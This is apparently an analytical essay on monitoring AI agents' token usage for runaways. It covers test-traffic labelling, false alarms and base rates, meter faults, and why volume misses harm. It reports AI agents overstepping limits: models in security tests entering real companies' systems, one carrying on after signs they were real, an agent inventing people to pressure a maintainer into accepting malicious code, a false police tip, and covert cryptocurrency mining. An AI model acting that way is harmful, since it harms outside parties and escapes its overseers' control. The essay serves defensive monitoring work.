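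Uber avoids that last mistake by giving the version under test canned responses instead of letting it make outside calls. Its engineers say that a separate copy of the whole system for testing needs extra hardware, drifts away from the real one, and stops working whenever another team installs faulty code on it. It also gives poor estimates of how much load the real system can take. Uber therefore expects its production services to receive both real and test traffic. DoorDash, a delivery company, does the same because imitating billions of real-time events in a separate copy is difficult and inefficient.

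These arguments apply more to an agent's tools than to its model. The shop rents its model, so its developers can test the same model through another key. But a copy of the order database would soon differ from the real one.

### What tests look like in a usage series

Automated tests tend to leave recognisable marks, but a legitimate scheduled job can leave any of them too:

| Mark | Why a test leaves it | A legitimate job with the same mark |
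|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | A timer starts each session | A check for late deliveries every ten minutes |
| Repeated prompts | The suite sends the same cases each time | A daily report that always uses the same instructions |
| One identity | All sessions use one test account | Any job that runs under its own account |
| Night hours | Developers schedule suites for quiet periods | Overnight sorting of complaints |
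| A step at each software release | The release process starts the suite | A job that updates the help pages after each release |
| No business result | Test sessions resolve no real complaint | A nightly fraud check that usually finds nothing |

The first four marks suggest only that a program started the sessions, not why. A job that sorts complaints overnight could easily have all four. The last two are better evidence, especially together, but the operator would still have to find the job's owner and ask.

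Regular, rapid sessions can also come from an attacker. KQL Search has a query that flags anyone who opens ten or more conversations with Microsoft's Copilot within ten minutes, as a possible automated search for weaknesses. A test suite that ran 1,500 sessions in three hours would average more than 80 every ten minutes, so a similar rule for the support agent would fire on every run.

Shadowed traffic has almost none of these signs because it copies the customers' timing and wording. If the shop shadowed all its traffic through the production key, the weekday total would double to 200 million tokens and keep its daily pattern, as if the shop had twice as many customers. The operator could detect this by looking for duplicate customer messages.

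### A nightly suite in the baseline

Suppose the shop has a regression suite of 300 cases that uses the production key. An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so the suite runs each case five times. At 50,000 tokens a session, one night's tests use:

$$300 \times 5 \times 50{,}000 = 75 \text{ million tokens}$$

The test suite's traffic raises the weekday total from 100 million to 175 million. If nobody removes that traffic from the training data, the detector treats 175 million as normal.

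The harm depends partly on the alert rule. A rule that alerts at twice the average would fire at 350 million tokens instead of 200 million, so a runaway could add almost 175 million in a day without triggering an alert. A 3σ rule is less affected if the suite uses nearly the same amount every night, because a constant addition raises the mean but not the standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 8 million assumed earlier, the limit rises from 124 million to 199 million, but a runaway that adds more than 24 million while the suite is running still triggers an alert.

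A test suite that runs on only some nights weakens the 3σ rule more than one that runs every night. If it runs on half of all weekdays, daily totals switch between about 100 million and 175 million tokens, with a mean of 137.5 million and a standard deviation of about 38 million. The limit is then about 252 million. On a day without the suite, a runaway agent could add 150 million tokens and stay below that limit.

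The test suite distorts hourly totals even more. If it runs for three hours from 02:00, it adds 25 million tokens to each hour, which normally has 0.25 million. Without the suite, a loop that used 5 million tokens in one of those hours would raise the total to 21 times its usual value, but while the suite is running, the same loop raises it by only 20%.

Someone may eventually move the test suite to its own key. Recorded production usage would then fall from 175 million to 100 million tokens on a weekday (43%), and from 95 million to 20 million on a weekend day (79%). The shop would have as many customers as before, but a manager looking at the chart could conclude that they were leaving. Breaking down the total wouldn't help, because sessions would fall from 3,500 to 2,000 while calls per session and tokens per call stayed the same, just as they would if demand had dropped. To tell the two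 cases apart, the operator would have to count distinct customers.

After the move, the old limit is far too high, much as it would be after an unnoticed runaway. With a limit of 199 million tokens, a runaway could use nearly as many as all the customers combined before triggering an alert. A median of the past eight Tuesdays would take about five weeks to settle at the new level. To avoid the wait, the operator can record the date of the move and subtract the suite's usage from earlier days.

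### Labelling tests at the source

Separating test traffic from the start is easier than subtracting it later. The simplest way is to give tests their own API key and, if the provider offers it, their own project or workspace. The operator then gets separate usage series without changing the agent's software, but only if developers use the right key.

Another option is an environment attribute, a label such as "production" or "staging" that a program attaches to every record it produces. The label identifies where the program runs, so it can't always distinguish test traffic from real use. Both a probe sent to the live agent and a developer's trial session with it would produce records labelled "production".

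In Uber's testing system, SLATE, the versions under test normally run in the production environment and call other production services (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022, *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE*). Because the environment doesn't distinguish test traffic from real traffic, Uber labels each request with a "tenancy", which might identify it as production traffic, a particular test or a shadow copy. The label stays with the request through every service that handles it. Uber suggests including it in logs and metrics so that developers can filter out tests, which helps prevent false alerts and skewed training data.

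For an agent, the label would have to pass from the session to each model call, tool call and subagent, and it is easy to lose along the way. Srivastava and colleagues found that requests started by a delayed event don't receive the label automatically, so Uber's engineers often store it with the event and restore it later. A support agent that queued refunds would similarly need to store the label with each refund.

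The operator also has to decide what counts as a test. Uber's sample labels classify health probes as production, so a filter that removed only the "testing" label would leave them in the baseline. This usually matters little. A probe that made one 5,000-token call every five minutes would add 1.4% to the support agent's weekday total. It would add 24% to the agent's usage at 02:00, but the added amount is constant, so a same-hour baseline could account for it.

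OpenTelemetry's *User agent* defines a standard attribute for labeling test traffic, `user_agent.synthetic.type`, with two standard values, "bot" and "test". A user agent here is any client program, such as a browser. The client can set the attribute to identify itself, or monitoring software can infer it from the name the client gives. Whoever writes the software decides what counts as synthetic, so two teams may label the same probe differently. The attribute is still in development and could change.

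Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a flag called DesignMode for messages sent while someone is designing or testing an agent. KQL Search's *Copilot Studio* reproduces a query by Alonso, dated 8 June 2026, that uses this flag to look for misuse outside working hours. The query, CopilotStudioOffHoursActivity, works in three steps:

1. It takes the messages an agent has received and removes those with DesignMode set to "True", along with any from two test channels.
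2. It keeps messages that arrived before 06:00 or from 20:00 onwards in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).
3. It groups them by channel and user, counts the messages and conversations, and lists the network addresses they came from.

The query runs every hour and raises a low-severity alert if anything is left. This could suit an internal agent that only office staff use. The support agent gets about five sessions between 02:00 and 03:00, so it would trigger an alert on most nights even when nothing is wrong. The fixed hours also need changing, because 20:00 UTC is 13:00 in California in summer.

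### What a trusted label can hide

Labelling test traffic improves the production baseline but can hide a runaway agent. Uber's alerting systems recognise test traffic and don't page anyone when it fails. That's reasonable for ordinary tests, which are supposed to fail when they find a fault. But testing an agent costs real money, and new faults often appear in tests first.

Suppose a new release of the support agent is missing the instruction for when to stop. If each of the test suite's 1,500 sessions ran for 100 calls and used 3.2 million tokens, the suite would use 4.8 billion tokens, as much as customers use in 48 weekdays. A detector that ignored everything labelled "test" would raise no alert.

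The operator can avoid this by excluding tests from the production baseline and monitoring them separately. A test suite should be easier to monitor than customer traffic because its size is known in advance. If it normally uses 75 million tokens, the shop could stop it automatically at 100 million. This limit can be much tighter than one on production because no customer would lose service if it were too low.

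If clients can label their own traffic as a test, anyone with a stolen production key can also use that label falsely to avoid the alerts. Similarly, Alonso's query would miss someone who misused a Copilot Studio agent at night through its test channel. It is safer for the operator's own systems to assign the label, based on the key or account, than to accept it from the client.

Uber treats unlabeled traffic as production by default, and so does Alonso's query. A developer who forgets to label test traffic may then cause a false alarm, but the opposite default would hide unlabeled production traffic from the detector.

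An operator can check a session's label against what the session does. SLATE lets developers attach only test accounts to a test environment, so that test riders don't get matched with real drivers. If the shop had a similar rule, a session labelled "test" that opened a real customer's order would justify an alert at any token count, because either the label would be wrong or a test would be acting on real data.

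### Tests that acted on real systems

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that an AI model had entered real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. All three cases involved Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates AI models. The models were supposed to work in a closed simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that affected three organisations. Each test asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network and told it that it had no internet access. The models reached real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. After encountering signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased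 research model stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

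Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting material for METR, which was to review the incidents independently. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. By Anthropic's account, it had already found all four incidents by then, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding them required a search of that size.

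Google's tests took place in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google said the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Google decided not to publish them because they had caused no damage. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them on Friday, 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

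Meta confirmed its case in early August. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the model entered another company's systems and made changes that Meta hasn't specified. The date of the test doesn't seem to be public.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies, including OpenAI, about the problem in late July. That may be how Meta and Google learned of it. Anthropic says it found its incidents through its own review and then notified Irregular.

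In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports that Irregular described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but wouldn't say whether other clients were affected. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and says the company fixed the problem on "the same day where everything happened". He presumably means the day someone discovered the problem, because the known incidents began months earlier.

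Usage totals don't appear to have helped find these incidents. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing transcripts. It says that checking all internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It doesn't mention token counts or spending. Even if each of the six runs had used ten times the average number of tokens, the total for all 141,006 runs would have risen by only 0.04%.

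Session length might have been more useful. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the sessions in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. That would be extraordinary for a support agent, but a difficult security test may often take that long. An operator would need to know how long comparable tests usually take to tell whether these sessions were unusual.

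The number of connections from the test machines to the internet would have been a much better measure. In a closed simulation the expected number is zero, so the detector can alert on the first connection without any statistics. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model contacted roughly 9,000 targets. The count would have to come from the network itself, since the people running the tests believed there was no connection to monitor.

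That rule wouldn't work for tests that need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet and the model took unauthorised actions there. The operator of such a test would need a list of permitted destinations and an alert for traffic to any other destination.

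An agent can send something it shouldn't even to a permitted destination. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's test traffic had reached the police's production system as a single form.

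## False alarms from legitimate changes in load

Some false positives remain after removing test traffic from the baseline, either by chance or because an agent's work has really changed. In a large fleet, false positives can outnumber runaways so heavily that people stop reading the alerts.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company runs 500 agents and checks four measures of each one every hour. That makes 500 × 4 × 24 = 48,000 checks a day. If the values followed a bell curve, a normal value would pass the upper 3σ limit with a probability of 0.00135, so chance alone would cause about 65 false alarms a day. Suppose also that one agent a day really runs away, and that the detector catches it 90% of the time. The share of alerts that are real is then:

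$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 65} \approx 1.4\%$$

An alert has about a 1 in 73 chance of being a real runaway. If runaways happened only once a month, the chance would be about 1 in 2,200.

A detector that catches 90% of runaways and wrongly flags only one normal value in 740 performs worse than most people would expect, because runaways are rare. Failing to account for that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that detects network break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick one.

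Axelsson then imagines a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software raises a false alarm on one normal event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real even if it never misses an intrusion. Catching more intrusions raises that share only slightly. With false alarms on one normal event in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real if the detector catches 70% of intrusions, and 66% are real if it catches all of them. Likewise, catching every runaway among the 500 agents would raise the share of real alerts only from 1.4% to 1.5%.

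Both calculations use invented figures. Axelsson accepts that one of his assumptions, that an attack affects a single event, is weaker for anomaly detection. For example, a runaway that lasted three hours and affected two measures could set off six alerts. About 8% of alerts would then be real, but the company would still have to deal with 65 false ones.

Very high token totals are probably more common than the bell curve predicts. With a heavier-tailed curve of the same standard deviation (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the 3σ limit would cause about 330 false alarms a day instead of 65.

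Raising the limit also reduces false alarms less with the heavy-tailed curve than with the bell curve. To get down to one false alarm a day, the company would need a limit of about 22σ instead of 4.1σ. For the support agent in a busy hour, with a mean of 10 million tokens and a standard deviation of 0.3 million, those limits are 16.6 million and 11.2 million tokens. A loop that added 5 million tokens to the mean would exceed the lower limit but not the higher one.

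### What legitimate changes do to usage

False alarms from legitimate changes tend to arrive in groups, because one cause can affect many agents. If a company moved all 500 of its agents to a new model that pushed one measure over its limit for each agent, it would get 500 alerts in the first hour and another 500 in the next.

The common kinds of change affect the three factors of total usage differently:

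| Change | Sessions | Calls per session | Tokens per call | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or new customer | Up | Similar | Similar | Lasting |
| Month-end | Up | Similar | Similar | A few days each month |
| Public holiday | Up or down | Similar | Similar | A day or more |
| Backfill (working through old cases) | Up | Similar | Similar | Until the backlog is gone |
| New model or prompt | Same | Up or down | Up or down | Until the next change |
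| Longer permitted task | Same | Up | Up | Lasting |
| Price change | Same | Same | Same | Lasting, in dollars only |

A backfill can look like a launch at first, but its size is known in advance. If the shop asks the support agent to sort 10,000 old complaints at 50,000 tokens each, the job should take about 500 million tokens, and usage well beyond that is worth investigating. A baseline built from the same hour each week can miss month-end load. The last working day of the month falls on different weekdays, so the past eight Tuesdays may not include one.

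A new default model can change a customer's usage without the customer having chosen it. In *Anormal usage since Grok 4.5?*, a user called ygi complained that the coding tool Cursor kept switching new sessions to Grok 4.5. Four days into the month, one audit of the user's code had used up the whole allowance for other companies' models, and fixing the problems it found had taken 57% of the allowance for Cursor's own models. Cursor replied that it had been trying out new default models. The audit may have been a big job, but a customer with no record of the new default could easily have suspected that an agent was stuck in a loop.

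Longer tasks also make the later calls larger. If the support agent's average session grew from 10 calls to 15, its token use would nearly double, from 50,000 to 97,500.

Companies rarely seem to publish how long their agents' sessions are, so it's hard to say how fast session length is changing. Most available figures show growth in users. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că Grok Bot costă prea mult* reports that Grok Bot, the agent sold by Musk's company SpaceX, had about 800,000 paying weekly users in early October 2026, more than twice as many as a month earlier. Musk also claimed that people use it more each week as it gains features. Both claims come from the seller, and neither is about session length. But if an agent's usage doubled every month, usage on a normal Tuesday would be about twice the median of the past eight Tuesdays, and a rule that alerts at twice that median would fire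 almost constantly.

A price change affects only measures based on money or on a share of a plan. In November 2026, OpenAI corrected a mistake that had undercounted use of its GPT-6.2 models. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, the same work then used up a subscriber's allowance 25% faster on the Sol model and 40% faster on Astra, so an Astra allowance that had lasted a week would last five days. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI korrigiert GPT-6.2-Limits und bleibt intransparent* points out that subscribers who see only a percentage can hardly tell such a change from a rise in their own use. Even OpenAI's more detailed view for some organisations can leave out subagents and background activity.

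### Tests for a legitimate change

Operators can divide usage by a measure of demand, such as the number of distinct customers. If customers and tokens have both tripled, the support agent still uses 50,000 tokens per customer. The agent must not be able to inflate the measure. If the operator counted sessions, for example, the out-of-office exchange would look like real demand. Dividing by demand can also hide a loop during a surge. A loop of 5 million tokens raises tokens per customer by 50% in an hour with 200 customers, but by only 17% in an hour with 600.

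Comparing an agent with its peers helps to find shared causes. If the shop's delivery and returns agents became busier at the same time as the support agent, a holiday or a marketing campaign is a likely explanation. But the shared cause could also be a fault, such as a broken order lookup that makes all three agents retry endlessly.

The record of releases shows whether a rise in usage began with a new model, prompt or tool. A match is only weak evidence that the rise is legitimate, because a release can also start a runaway. If a team releases something every day, every rise will follow a recent release. The record also won't include changes made by a supplier, such as Cursor's new default.

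An operator can also set the alarm to go off only when usage stays above the limit for, say, two consecutive hours. If the hours were independent, this would cut the 65 false alarms a day to about one every 11 days. In practice, one unusually busy hour often follows another, so the reduction would be smaller. The rule filters out brief peaks but not the lasting increases caused by launches or new prompts. It also delays detection, and Mandiant's accounting agent did its damage before an hourly detector would have had a second value to check.

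Requiring any two of the four measures to agree would cut the false alarms to about one a week, again assuming independence. But tokens, cost and total calls rise together whatever the cause, so agreement among them adds little evidence of a runaway. It's better to pair tokens with a measure that extra customers shouldn't affect, such as the share of tool calls that repeat the previous one. Requiring both to agree makes misses more likely: if each measure independently caught 90% of runaways, the pair would catch 81%. The pair would also miss the out-of-office exchange, because those sessions don't repeat any calls.

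### A product recall and a new prompt

Suppose the shop recalls a kettle and the support agent's sessions triple, from 2,000 to 6,000 a weekday. Total usage rises to 300 million tokens. Usage in the busy hour reaches 30 million, 67 standard deviations above its mean, so any of the detectors would fire.

Now suppose that demand stays the same, but a new prompt tells the agent to check stock, delivery status and refund rules before every answer. Calls per session triple from 10 to 30. Because the context grows with each call, a session now uses 330,000 tokens, and the weekday total rises to 660 million. That is 6.6 times the original total, whereas tripling the number of sessions would only have tripled it.

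| Test | Product recall | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by demand | 50,000 tokens per customer, as before | 330,000 tokens per customer |
| Compare with peers | Returns agent also busier | No change in other agents |
| Check the releases | No release | Rise begins with the release |
| Require persistence | Lasts for days | Lasts until someone edits the prompt |
| Require tokens and calls per session to agree | Only tokens rise | Both rise |

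Dividing usage by the number of customers writing in is enough to explain the rise during the recall. The release record would be misleading here, because a recall isn't a software change and wouldn't appear there unless the shop also lists business events. Persistence would also be misleading, because the rise lasts as long as customers keep writing in.

The new prompt is harder to judge because the release record is the only evidence of an innocent explanation, and a prompt that had lost its instruction for when to stop could produce the same rise at the same moment. The operator can check how calls are distributed across sessions. If nearly all sessions now take about 30 calls and then end on their own, the agent is doing more work per customer but has not run away. If most still take 10 calls and a few take hundreds, or if sessions stop only when they reach a limit, the operator has a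 real problem.

If the prompt's author expected 30 calls and accepted the cost, the alert was a false positive and the prompt doesn't need fixing. If the author expected 12, the alert was correct even though no agent ran away, because someone has to repair the prompt. Either way, the old session threshold is now useless, because every session would exceed the 250,000 tokens that AWS's rule allowed, producing 2,000 alerts a weekday.

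### The meter jump of 1 November 2026

A usage reading can jump even when activity hasn't changed. Over the Halloween weekend of 2026, Grok Bot subscribers complained that their weekly usage meters had jumped. IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* describes a user whose bot had finished its work before midnight with about half the allowance left. By morning the meter showed 100%, though the user said nothing had been running. Another meter went from 44% to 87% in 24 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High*.

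Grok Bot is also available through Cursor, which SpaceX owns, and many of the complaints appeared on Cursor's forum. According to Under30CEO's *AI Pricing Shock*, which relies on a report by MadRobot, a Cursor staff member called the jump a fault and said it happened in the early hours of 1 November, UTC. The staff member reportedly added that counters were still too high after a related incident had been marked resolved. Under30CEO treats the cause as unconfirmed.

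Other accounts differ. IBTimes Australia reports that Grok's official account gave two causes: lower allowances, because the service was expensive to run, and a separate dashboard fault that briefly showed high readings but didn't affect the actual metering. Diario TI's *Grok Bot choca con el costo de la IA agéntica* relays TechCrunch's view that the only cause was the deliberate cut TechRadar reported, not an error.

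The reported numbers fit a mixture of the two. Halving an allowance doubles the percentage used, so 44% would become 88% and 50% would become 100%, which is close to what users saw. TechRadar also lists a jump from 35% to 78%, a little more than double. But IBTimes UK reports one meter that alternated between about 77% and 100%, and another that fell from 100% on Sunday to 52% on Monday. A single cut in allowances can't explain either. All these figures come from users, and nobody seems to have audited them.

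Some of the jumps may also have been real usage. Grok Bot can keep working after a user closes the app, and some subscriptions share one allowance between Grok Bot, Grok and Cursor. In the forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, Cursor's staff said another strange-looking drain was expected behaviour. Once a bot had used up its weekly allowance, it began spending Cursor credits on models the user had never selected.

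For users whose bots were idle, the jump was a false alarm caused by how usage was measured, either because the count was wrong or because the allowance had shrunk. Even so, one subscriber's team stopped work because it couldn't tell how much capacity it had left.

Providers' meters have failed in other ways too:

- In October 2024, wrong usage data made some of OpenAI's API customers hit limits they hadn't reached, as OpenAI's *Erroneous usage data for some API users* (2024) records. The bad reading cut off legitimate work.
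- Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* (2025) reports that some use of its Sonnet model counted as use of Opus, a different model. Anthropic reset everyone's limits.
- From 1 May 2026, a bug charged some Cursor customers' usage to the wrong allowance, according to Cursor's *Auto Usage on Legacy Annual Individual Plans*.
- A Cursor user's meter stayed at 68% for days of heavy use and then jumped to 100%, in the thread *Usage Limits Bug*. The jump came from real usage, but from several days of it.
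- Anthropic's *Outage in usage reporting* (2026) describes more than a day of errors and missing data in February, which Anthropic later restored. A detector that assigned the restored tokens to the hour they arrived would have recorded a huge spike.

A meter can also read too low, which is more dangerous if software depends on it. In *High Load, and usage percentage shows 0% and does not update*, a Cursor user said that an automated program checked the displayed percentage before starting each task. The display was stuck at 0%, so the program kept going and used more than the user had intended.

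An operator that keeps its own token count can check it when the provider's figure jumps. If only the provider's figure rose, the cause could be a faulty meter or a stolen key, so the operator should rule out theft before dismissing the alert.

### Missed runaways and ignored alerts

To see how many runaways a higher limit would miss among the 500 agents, suppose that a typical runaway raises one measure by about 4.3 standard deviations, the size at which a 3σ limit catches 90%. With bell-curve noise, the options are:

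| Limit | False alarms a day | Runaways caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1,092 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 3σ | 65 | 90% | 1.4% |
| 3.5σ | 11 | 78% | 7% |
| 4σ | 1.5 | 61% | 29% |
| 4.5σ | 0.2 | 41% | 72% |

The "caught" column assumes that someone investigates every alert. At ten minutes each, the 65 daily alerts from the 3σ limit would take almost 11 hours. If staff had time for only one in five of them, chosen at random, they would find 18% of runaways. With the 4σ limit they would find 61%, because there would be few enough alerts to investigate them all. The 4σ limit finds more runaways whenever staff skip more than about a third of the 3σ alerts.

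It is less clear how many alerts people actually skip. There seems to be no published count for AI agents, and Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms people watching for intrusions will tolerate. Research he cited on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators have completely lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. His own judgement was that nobody would still care if only 2% of alarms were real. Even people much more patient than he assumed would probably stop responding if only 1.4% were real.

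### Checking every alert automatically

A low hit rate matters much less if software investigates the alerts first. An automatic check could divide usage by demand, look up recent releases and search the flagged session's trace for repeated calls. Even if each check used a language model and took as many tokens as a normal support session, 65 checks a day would take 3.3 million tokens, about 3% of the support agent's weekday usage alone.

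Suppose the check wrongly passes on 5% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real runaways. People would then see about four alerts a day, one in five of them real, and the company would still catch about 86% of runaways. That seems tolerable, so the reply works for a 3σ limit, but it doesn't justify making the detector arbitrarily sensitive. At 2σ, the same check would pass on about 55 false alarms a day, nearly as many as the 3σ limit produces without the check.

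The check also needs information that the detector didn't have. If it uses only the same token totals, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. Its errors may also come in groups. For example, if a new model pushes 500 agents over their limits, a check that doesn't account for the change could pass on all 500 alerts, while one that dismisses every alert after a release could miss a runaway agent among them.

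*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returns to Axelsson's base-rate argument and calls for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. An operator that recorded the cause of each false alarm might find, for example, that a third of them came from month-end jobs, and could then prevent those alarms with a calendar entry.

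Wrongly dismissed runaways are much harder to find. With these error rates, the check would dismiss about 62 alerts a day, of which only about one every three weeks would be a real runaway. Someone who reviewed five dismissed alerts a day would find a missed runaway about once every nine months. Operators can instead plant artificial runaways, as they can when testing an alert rule, which would let them estimate within days how often the check dismisses runaways.

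## What usage volume cannot show

An operator who plants artificial runaways learns whether the detector notices extra usage. The test doesn't show whether an agent that does harm would use anything extra. The case for monitoring volume assumes that it would, and rests on three premises:

1. Work within an agent's scope, meaning the work its operator wants done, has a stable usage pattern.
2. An agent that leaves its scope changes its usage volume.
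3. The change is large compared with normal variation at the level where the operator looks, such as a session or an hourly total.

If all three are true, an operator who watches volume will notice an agent that leaves its scope. But a change in volume doesn't prove that an agent has left its scope, because a product recall or a new prompt can change the volume just as much.

### An idea from computer security

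Dorothy Denning made this argument in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She proposed that anyone who exploits a computer's weaknesses has to use the computer abnormally, so software could find break-ins by comparing each user's activity with that user's past behaviour. Her measures included counts of events, the time between events and the amount of a resource used. She suggested judging them by fixed limits or by a mean and standard deviation, among other methods, much as operators now judge token totals.

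However, Denning counted more than high volume as abnormal use. In one of her examples, a user leaking documents might log in at odd hours or send data to a remote printer he doesn't normally use, and he could do either without being more active than usual. An operator who watches only token totals leaves out the part of Denning's model that would detect the unusual printer use.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors against network attacks, despite years of research. One of their reasons was that these detectors find activity that differs from the past, while operators need to know whether that activity is harmful. The data alone can't show this, partly because organisations differ in what they allow.

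Their criticism is mainly about false alarms, but because unusual activity is not the same as harmful activity, monitoring also misses some harm. The second premise fails if harmful activity can look normal.

### How stable normal work is

The support agent's hourly totals are stable largely because each one combines many sessions. If n sessions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of s, their total has a standard deviation of s√n. For example, if sessions average 50,000 tokens and s is 25,000, an hour with 200 sessions averages 10 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 25,000 × √200 ≈ 0.35 million, or about 3.5% of the total.

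A 3σ rule would flag a session that used 75,000 more tokens than expected, but it would flag the hour only if the excess reached about 1.06 million. The first and third premises are therefore in tension, because usage is most stable at the levels of aggregation where one session affects the total least.

For some agents, even total usage has no stable pattern. These include research agents whose questions vary in difficulty and the coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested. Stable usage also doesn't prove that an agent is working within its scope. If an agent has sent customers' addresses to the wrong company since its first day, its baseline includes those sessions.

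### Harm at normal volume

Suppose a customer quotes someone else's order number by mistake, and the support agent refunds that order to her. The session makes 10 calls and uses 50,000 tokens, the same as if the agent had refunded the correct order, so the mistake doesn't change call or token counts at any level.

Harm can even reduce usage. If a faulty prompt made the agent skip its checks and refund everyone who asked, a session might take four calls instead of ten. Allowing for context that grows with each call, those four calls would use 12,800 tokens, and the weekday total would fall from 100 million tokens to about 26 million. An alert set only for high values would not fire, and a manager might welcome the savings. A minimum threshold would catch the faulty prompt, but it would miss an isolated session that skipped its checks.

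The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found harmful actions among ordinary runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

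AISI ran these evaluations with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' filters against hacking switched off, so its counts don't show how often ordinary agents misbehave in customer deployments. They do show that such actions can have little effect on total usage. If each of the 10 runs used 10% more tokens than it otherwise would have, the total for all 122 rose by about 0.8%. Even if each used twice as many, the total rose by about 8%, which differences between the seven models could easily hide. However, one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions, so that session might have stood out if measured separately.

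AISI noticed the behaviour because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The data stood out because of its route, not its amount. The behaviour began on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### When leaving the scope does raise usage

For a fast loop, the second premise is true almost by definition, because the fault is that the agent does more. There is also some evidence that agents with higher usage are more likely to exceed their permitted limits in other ways. OpenAI studied this after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Some agents had joined an unauthorised message board, and agents were more likely to join the longer OpenAI let them work.

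Failure seems to have been an important reason. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent that can't finish a task keeps trying, and may eventually take actions it shouldn't.

High usage is a reasonable guide for an operator deciding which sessions to read first. It can't show what happened in them, because an agent working honestly on a very hard task also uses a lot of tokens.

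A case from Alibaba supports volume monitoring less than it appears to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes training an agent model called ROME. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. It then checked its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining, which took capacity away from training and raised costs.

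The alerts came from the kind of traffic, even though mining needs a lot of computing for as long as it runs and so should be easy to detect by volume. The paper describes the higher costs as a consequence of the mining, not as the clue that revealed it. Token counts might not have helped at all, because an agent can start a mining program with a short command, and the program then uses processors but no tokens. Even processor use might have looked normal, because training tends to keep processors busy anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence for monitoring how much an agent uses, although it is good evidence for monitoring the infrastructure around the agent.

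### A loop below every threshold

Suppose a fault restarts an old refund job once an hour. Each time, the support agent makes one call of 5,000 tokens, pays the same customer $10 and ends the session. Nothing in the agent's process will stop this, so it is runaway activity, but the usage is tiny:

| Measure | Normal | Added by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the hour from 02:00 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
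| Tokens in a busy hour | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Tokens on a weekday | 100 million | 120,000 |
| Tokens in one session | 50,000 | None, as each session uses only 5,000 |

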